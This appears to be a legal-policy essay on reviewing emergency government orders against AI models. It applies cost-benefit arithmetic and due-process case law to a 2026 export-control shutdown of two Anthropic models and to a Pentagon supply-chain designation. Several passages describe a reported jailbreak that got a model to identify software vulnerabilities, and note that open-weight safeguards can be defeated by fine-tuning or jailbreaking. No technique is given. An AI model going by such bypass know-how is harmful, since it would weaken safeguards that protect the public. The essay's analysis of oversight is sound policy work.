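# Reviewing emergency government action against AI models after the fact

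## Why a government may act first and be reviewed later

Governments usually give a person or company a hearing before taking something away from them. With some dangers, they act first and hear objections later, as when an inspector condemns food in a warehouse or a regulator suspends a bank officer. An emergency order here means a government order that takes effect before the affected party has had a hearing. After-the-fact review, also called ex post review, is the examination of such an order, once it is in force, by someone with the power to end it.

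AI models are a recent target of emergency government action. In June 2026, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The order was not based on a law written for stopping AI systems. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Congress has not enacted a federal regime for halting AI systems. Much of the relevant law is therefore older, and its leading cases concern poultry, disability benefits, a racehorse and an Iowa bank.

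### Two ways to be wrong

A government with the power to halt AI models can make two opposite mistakes: it can wait while harm mounts, or it can stop something harmless. Perez points out that people can make the same mistakes with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station and got caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, but none of them pressed the marked button, and he died ten days later. Anyone can also press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

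There is some evidence that the first mistake is common. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Some of those cases were not errors, because nobody had the technical means to stop the system. The figure also doesn't show how often the second mistake happens, because a collection of harms doesn't include useful systems that were switched off needlessly.

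### When acting pays

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off precise. Let p be the chance that the threat is real. Let H be the harm per day that the order prevents if the threat is real, after subtracting what the order itself costs. Let C be the cost per day of the order if there was no threat: lost revenue for the company, lost work for its customers. For each day in force, the order gains H with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting pays when

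pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (H + C).

In an invented example, missing a real threat costs $50 million (H) and stopping a false one costs $10 million (C). The government should then act if the chance that the threat is real is above 10/60, or about 17%. It should therefore act against some threats that are probably not real, because missing a real one costs five times as much as stopping a false one.

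The rule comes from the law of injunctions. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), Judge Posner considered whether a distributor of surgical staplers should keep its preliminary injunction, a court order issued after hearing both sides that lasts until the case is decided. Under his version of the rule, a judge should grant the injunction only if the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm to the plaintiff if it is refused, exceeds the defendant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm to the defendant if it is granted. A government seeking to justify an emergency order is roughly in the plaintiff's position. Posner also let harm to third parties count on either side, which is relevant to AI models because much of the harm from switching one off falls on its users.

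He also presented the formula as an aid to thinking, not a new legal standard, and conceded that judges usually cannot put numbers on its terms. Putting numbers on them is even harder for AI, because nobody has a reliable way to measure p for a novel threat and H is easy to exaggerate. Raising H from 50 to 5,000 lowers the threshold to 0.2%, so an official free to assert a catastrophe could justify almost any order. This is one reason to write a trigger into the law, a finding the official must make before an emergency order is lawful.

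Quick review reduces the cost of a mistaken order by ending it sooner. At 10 million a day, a mistaken order costs 50 million if review ends it on day 5 and 190 million if it ends on day 19. Quick and accurate review also makes it reasonable to act on thinner evidence. Suppose a real threat would last nineteen days, and suppose (generously) that the reviewer ends every mistaken order and leaves every correct one alone. A correct order then gains 19 × 50 = 950 million. If review ends mistaken orders on day 5, acting is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the threat is real, exceeds 50/(950 + 50), which is 5%. If mistaken orders run the full nineteen days, the threshold is back at 17%. This reasoning also gives officials an excuse to act on thin evidence when review is neither quick nor accurate.

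One case is weaker than another if the threat is less likely (a lower p), less grave (a lower H) or less urgent, meaning that less of the harm would occur before a hearing could take place. A weaker case can still justify an order. At p = 30%, the order in the example is clearly justified. But if H falls to 5 while C stays at 10, the threshold rises to 67%, and an order at p = 30% is not justified, even if the threat later turns out to be real. Expansion is the use of an emergency power in weaker cases than those for which lawmakers created it.

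Officials have some reason to set the threshold too low. They take the blame when they fail to meet a threat, while the company and its customers bear the losses from an unnecessary order. An official who counts only a tenth of C in effect uses a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%.

### What an order can still reach

How much harm an order prevents depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can patch it, restrict it or switch it off, so an order to a single company can take effect within hours. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible, because people run the copies on their own machines and nobody can recall them. Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan,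 Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can get past them by fine-tuning the model (training it further) or jailbreaking it (prompting it in a way that defeats the safeguards).

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* concludes that a switch-off power applies fully only to hosted models, and that the time to intervene on open weights is before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes part of this. Most people download open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of those companies. On this view, the main gap in US reach is facilities and users abroad.

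Both can be right, since an order after release can prevent some harm without preventing most of it. How much it prevents depends on who stops using the model. Ordinary businesses would obey a ban, but a determined attacker would keep a copy. In the invented example, an order prevents 60 million of harm a day and costs 10 million whether or not the threat is real, which leaves the net benefit of 50 million used above. If an order against released weights prevented only a fifth of the harm, it would prevent 12 million a day, or 2 million after costs, and the threshold would rise from 17% to 83%. The threshold would stay at 17% if the same order were issued the day before release.

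Open weights also weaken the case for orders against hosted models. Maldonado argues that before restricting a US hosted model, the government should show that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems; if it is, the order adds no security and sends users to models that no US authority can switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that holds for dangerous capabilities too, an order against a hosted model mostly delays access to them by months.

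### When the hearing may come second

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth forbids the states to do so. Due process ordinarily includes a hearing before the loss becomes final, but the courts have long accepted that the government may sometimes impose the loss first and hold the hearing afterward.

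An early leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health officials demanded forty-seven barrels of poultry from a cold storage plant, saying the poultry was putrid and that they intended to destroy it. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy such food and did not provide for a hearing. When the company refused, the officials shut down its entire business until it gave in. The company sued, arguing among other things that there was no emergency because poultry in cold storage would keep for three months, which left ample time for a hearing.

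The Court upheld the ordinance. The officials had heard only one side before making their finding, so it did not bind the owner. The owner could sue afterwards, and the people who had destroyed the food would then have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat. Justice Peckham left the need for a prior hearing in an emergency largely to the legislature's discretion, and asked who would guard the barrels until a hearing took place. His reasoning depends heavily on the later lawsuit, because without it the inspector's finding would be final.

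The company's lawyer replied that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence, so the owner could never prove that it had been wholesome. This was a good argument, and Peckham's opinion did not answer it. The problem is smaller for a hosted model, because the provider can preserve it while it is switched off, a reviewer can test it, and the provider can switch it on again. The U.S. Supreme Court was more critical of the shutdown of the whole business, which it said seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". But the company had chosen not to press the point, so the remark did not settle how broad an emergency order may be.

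The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it believed his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to respond, and he replied in writing. The Social Security Administration then stopped his payments. Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and eventually an evidentiary hearing, but he went to court instead, arguing that he was entitled to that hearing before the payments stopped.

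He lost. The Court held that what process is due depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would take

On the first, Eldridge would get full back payment if he won later, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. On the second, the decision rested mostly on written medical reports, which a live hearing would do little to improve. On the third, giving everyone a prior hearing on demand would be expensive.

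These factors overlap with C, p and H, although the Court put no numbers on them and also considered the value of extra procedure, which the simple formula omits. Applied to an AI company, they favour the government less than they did in Eldridge's case. Back payment made delay tolerable for him, but a company that loses customers to a rival can recover that loss only if some law gives it a claim for money. Before his payments stopped, Eldridge had no hearing but did see the reasons and answer them, so the case better supports skipping a trial-like hearing than skipping notice.

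In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how soon a hearing must follow government action. Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York, and in June 1976 a urine test found a drug in one of them after a race. He said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Under the state's rules, a positive test created a presumption that the trainer had drugged the horse or been careless in guarding it, and a racing steward suspended his licence for fifteen days.

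The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing. The state needed only probable cause, and an expert's report of the test result, "although untested and not beyond error", was enough at that stage. But the Court held that the rules for the hearing after suspension were unconstitutional as applied to Barchi, because they set no date for the hearing, gave the racing board up to thirty days after it to rule, and kept the suspension in force throughout. A trainer with a fifteen-day suspension could easily serve all of it before the state had to prove anything. The Court saw little or no state interest in delay, and required a hearing that would begin and finish "without appreciable delay".

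Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a longer delay in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). About six weeks later, the FDIC suspended him without first hearing from him. He asked for an immediate hearing, and the agency scheduled one for nineteen days after his request, but he sued before it took place. The statute allowed up to thirty days for the hearing and sixty more for the decision.

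The justices unanimously found ninety days acceptable in many cases, "perhaps most". To judge a delay, they looked at the private interest and the harm that waiting does to it, the government's reasons for the delay, and the likelihood that the first decision was mistaken. They gave the last factor the most weight. A grand jury, independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause to believe that the banker had committed a felony. The indictment had also done most of the damage to his reputation, so the suspension added little. An acquittal would have ended the suspension at once, which gave him a second way to end it that Barchi never had.

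The Constitution probably sets only a loose limit on how long the review of an order against an AI model can take. At the invented cost of 10 million a day, a mistaken order that lasts ninety days would cost 900 million. Whether a court would allow that much time should depend on whether anyone outside the agency had examined the evidence before the agency issued the order. Without an equivalent of the grand jury, the government's position looks closer to New York's in Barchi's case, though New York at least had a laboratory test. None of these four cases involved national security or secret evidence, either of which could lead a court to defer more to the government. A legislature that wants mistakes corrected within days will have to set that deadline itself.

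### The parts of an emergency power

Congress had to do something similar for bank officers. The suspension power at issue in *Mallen*, as first enacted in 1966, gave the officer no hearing at any stage and the agency almost no standard to apply. Congress rewrote the law in 1978, after a lower court ruled in 1976 that a suspended officer was entitled to a prompt hearing after the suspension. The 1978 version is a useful example for naming the parts of any emergency power.

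| Part | What it settles | The 1978 bank-officer law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The finding an official must make before the order is lawful | A charge of a serious crime of dishonesty, and a finding that the officer may threaten depositors or public confidence |
| Decision-maker | Who may issue the order | The federal agency that regulates the bank |
| Written record | What the official must put on paper, and when | Written notice at the start; written reasons if the agency later rules against the officer |
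| Duration | How long the order can run | Until the criminal case finally ends or the agency lifts the suspension |
| Reviewer | Who examines the order and can end it | The same agency, through its members or designated employees |
| Standard of review | How closely the reviewer examines the official's judgment, from deference to a fresh decision | The agency reconsiders the threat, and the officer must show that there is none or that it is unlikely |
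| Default rule | Whether the order lapses or continues if the reviewer misses the deadline | It continues |
| Remedy | What the affected party gets if the order was wrong | An end to the suspension, or a change in its terms |
| Reporting | Who else learns that the government has used the power | The bank receives a copy of the notice |

Several of these choices favour the agency. It reviews its own order, the officer carries the burden of proof, and if the agency misses its ninety-day deadline, the officer stays suspended unless a court steps in. In *Mallen*, the grand jury's finding offset much of this advantage. The law that failed in *Barchi* also kept the suspension in place by default, but it set no deadline for starting the hearing.

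## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models under export-control law, which governs what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The order had no end date, but the government withdrew it on June 30, before any court had ruled on it.

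### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

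Within three days, the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. It is not clear how the report reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

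Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say what the danger was.

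Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement by the head of Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting software for lawyers. If the ninety minutes began when Anthropic received the letter, the deadline was 6:51 pm. Anthropic's accounts do not mention the ninety minutes and say only that the order took effect immediately.

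The order covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Rothrock learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

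Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes daily talks after the order took effect. Legion sued on June 23. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. It also gave access to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

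Sources count the length of the shutdown differently because they use different end dates. The order was withdrawn after eighteen days, on June 30, and Fable 5 returned after nineteen, on July 1. Rothrock counts eighteen days and dates the return of Legion's access to June 30. The wait for a hearing in *Mallen* was also nineteen days. During the shutdown, Anthropic negotiated with the department that issued the order, but no one independent of that department heard the company's case.

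### Two accounts of the flaw

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest defence of the order, given by David Sacks, who had formerly led AI policy at the White House. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. He compared what it unlocked to a working cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

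Officials gave less detail. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not say whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak before June 12. When the order ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

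Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws the model had found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

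After the order, Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, the jailbreak did very little to justify the order, which would have failed Maldonado's test of whether the capability is already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it had tested, so Amazon and the government could check the results. The government has not published a rebuttal.

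The government had a better argument than the one Sacks made, but to justify an emergency order it also needed some evidence that this particular technique made a wider breach more likely. Fable's safeguards were all that kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. A small weakness might lead to a larger one, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Because the potential harm was so large, an official could reasonably act on a low probability of harm. But that reasoning applies to every powerful model, since all of them have imperfect safeguards. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

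The public record does not show whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. In its statement that evening, the company called the order a misunderstanding and did not mention any earlier request. By June 30 it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. If the government did ask for a fix before June 12, this repair shows that the request was feasible. But because the repair took less than three weeks, it also supports trying a short deadline before a worldwide shutdown.

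Some observers suspected another motive, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. An independent reviewer could have examined that suspicion by requesting the evidence officials had on June 12 and asking why they singled out one company.

### The "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, usually by publishing a rule that lists which items need a licence and for which destinations. BIS can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for certain exports.

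The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters typically concern sales to particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. The letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review.

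One of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on was section 744.22(b) of the regulations (15 CFR 744.22), which applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this finding some factual basis. But the order applied the same ban to every foreign person in the world, including Legion's developers in Canada, a close US ally. The law firm found no precedent for using the provision this way.

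The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Two features help the government's case. The provision is not limited to particular countries, and it mentions informing individual companies as one way to impose a control. But it covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment, and nothing public shows that Fable or Mythos went through that process.

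Both provisions also require the export of an item that the regulations cover. Mayer Brown notes that if the models themselves were the controlled item, Commerce was treating a model, as opposed to its weights (the parameters that make it up) or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The weights fit the law more easily, but Rozenshtein points out that controlling them would barely have affected ordinary users, because a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw.

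The order therefore depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Under the regulations, exports include sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably neither, because the user receives text and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The rule on deemed exports also does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

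BIS's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power the government may already have.

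The first of the government's two plausible replies is distillation, in which a rival asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access can therefore give away some of the technology over time, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But the exclusion of object code suggests that access is not a release merely because someone could use it to extract the technology.

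The other reply, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. This would support a control on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

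Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The government had a reasonable case for controlling some dangerous outputs but a weak one for banning all foreign use. Mayer Brown also says that once the department knew which technical features worried it, it could have acted more openly by publishing a temporary classification covering every model that had them.

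### Who could have reviewed the order

Lutnick's letter invited Anthropic to apply for a licence, but an application does not test whether the licence requirement was justified. The export regulations separately allow an appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. In this case, an official who reports to the Secretary would have had to review a letter the Secretary signed. Delay favours the government, because the rules require a decision only within a reasonable time and the order stays in force meanwhile unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

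People harmed by a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows a court to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the agency's record. But Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. A court therefore has no ordinary way to decide whether the evidence of the jailbreak reasonably supported the June 12 order, which is the most useful question to ask about it.

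Plaintiffs can still bring two kinds of claim. The first is that officials exceeded the power Congress gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, allowed such a claim under an earlier export law with a similar exemption. A plaintiff could argue on this ground that using a hosted model is not an export. A judge could answer that legal question without secret evidence, but courts usually require a clear excess of power, and the government can win even if its view of the facts was badly wrong.

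The alternative is a constitutional claim, and due process would have been the natural one for Anthropic. The letter gave no specific reasons, so the company knew less about the case against it than Eldridge did when he lost his disability benefits. The government also had nothing like the grand jury's finding in *Mallen*. It would have replied that national security and the speed of cyberattacks justified acting before a hearing. Even if a court accepted that, it would still have had to consider how soon a hearing must follow, and the order did not provide for one.

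Anthropic complied with the order, called it disproportionate, and negotiated instead of bringing that claim. It had filed confidentially for an initial public offering a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a long lawsuit against a government whose cooperation it needed.

An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order on June 23. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Rothrock later testified that two of the company's engineers had been using the model when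 access ended, and that he had four large projects under way. If Legion had already launched a product that depended on Fable 5, the order would have taken that product offline too.

A customer has a weaker case than the company that receives the order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government stopped paying the home for their care, because the action affected them only indirectly. Legion could answer that the order directly barred its Canadian developers. Legion's claim that the department had exceeded its powers did not depend on a right to a hearing and was probably stronger.

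No judge ruled on these arguments, because the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued and Legion then dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

A case becomes moot when the dispute has ended and a court will no longer decide it. Legion withdrew from the case before any court had to rule on mootness, and it might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off it. The Commerce Department expressly kept the option of restricting Anthropic's models again, which would have helped Legion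 make a similar argument.

But Legion had its model back, and a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers for a ruling that would mostly benefit others. Mootness is therefore a problem of incentives as well as doctrine. If the government ends an order when it starts to look vulnerable in court, the people with the right to challenge it lose most of their reason to do so, and the government can use the same legal theory again. There is no evidence that the lawsuit caused this withdrawal, since talks with Anthropic had already produced the partial release of June 26, but the legal theory behind the order still survived.

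Members of Congress also examined the order but could not end it. On June 18 a group of House members wrote to the department about this new use of export controls, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). At the July hearing, held after the models were back online, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

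### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick attached conditions to the release. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes Lutnick's letter of June 30, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, dedicated research teams and computing power.

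Many of these commitments are sensible precautions, and some continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. But the jailbreak concerned one technique and one model, while the commitments cover models that did not yet exist. A reviewer deciding whether the June 12 order was justified could have upheld, narrowed or ended it. Negotiation gave the government broader terms than any of those outcomes, and Anthropic had to bargain while its best models were switched off.

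The department also reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition does not mention a threat. The regulation would still require an official to find an unacceptable risk, but a broken promise about testing or sharing information could now prompt that finding. A power first used against an alleged cyberweapon could plausibly expand into a way to enforce a cooperation agreement.

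In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next AI company cooperate if the company did not want to. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route set out in the president's executive order.

### Requests without an order

On June 2, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a voluntary framework for the most capable models within sixty days. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), developers would ask the government whether a new model is covered and, if it is, give the government exclusive access for up to thirty days. Selected "trusted partners" would then get the model ahead of the general public.

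The government was making such requests before the framework existed. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 was partially released, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit, which it called a "short-term step". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) notes that OpenAI agreed "without any public order".

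A request can be better than an order because it can be narrower, it disrupts fewer people when the product is not yet on sale, and a careful company might choose a staged release anyway. But it removes almost everything that after-the-fact review depends on, since the official makes no finding, writes no reasons and sets no end date. A customer left off the list would first have to prove that the government, not the company, had made the decision. The company could prove it, but had little reason to start a dispute with the government two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest models.

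The administration finished the framework by the start of August but chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. A White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Kessler's testimony supports that view, since a company that declines to participate can expect officials to consider an export order. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which cannot be recalled by a later order.

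Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and sued on September 1 to speed up the answer. "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", it argued. Rothrock supported the suit with a sworn statement. He said he could plan around strict rules but not secret ones, and was considering moving engineers from product work to building backups in case another model disappeared. He had filed his own requests for records about the export order in June. The first agency to respond took fifty-eight days and denied his request for faster processing.

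On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it had found thirty records, sixty pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of them is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for properly classified national security information, although the White House official had called it unclassified in August. Those positions are hard to reconcile unless someone classified the framework afterwards.

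Another twenty-eight records are messages to AI companies, dated from late June to mid-September, identifying which partners could have a model before its release. So officials were still deciding matters for individual companies months after the emergency had ended, under criteria that outsiders could not read. The government pointed to only one document for the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order from May, and withheld that as well. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for secrecy.

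## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but it had already sued the government over an earlier one. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred it from Pentagon work immediately and without a hearing. He cited national security, while Anthropic said he was punishing it for criticising the government during a contract dispute. In August a federal judge in California agreed with Anthropic, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon.

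An order is pretextual if the official's stated reason for it is not the real one. A pretext differs from a mistake about the threat, which better evidence might correct. A reviewer who suspects a pretext has to find out both whether the evidence was good enough and why the official acted.

### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

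In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth replied that no vendor should have a veto over the military. Both sides also made their case in public.

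On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

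The formal designation of March 3 was narrower than either post. It barred Anthropic's products from certain Pentagon systems, whether Anthropic or another contractor supplied them. The public could still use Claude, and the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove the model from its own systems.

The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, sought an "approval role" in operations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

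Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process, exceeded its legal authority and acted without good evidence. The government told the appeals court that Claude posed "an untenable security risk" and that Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026).

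### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases, as Lawfare explains. The table draws on the California ruling for section 3252 and on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for section 4713. The second ruling is from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology, so as to disrupt or deny its use, for example |
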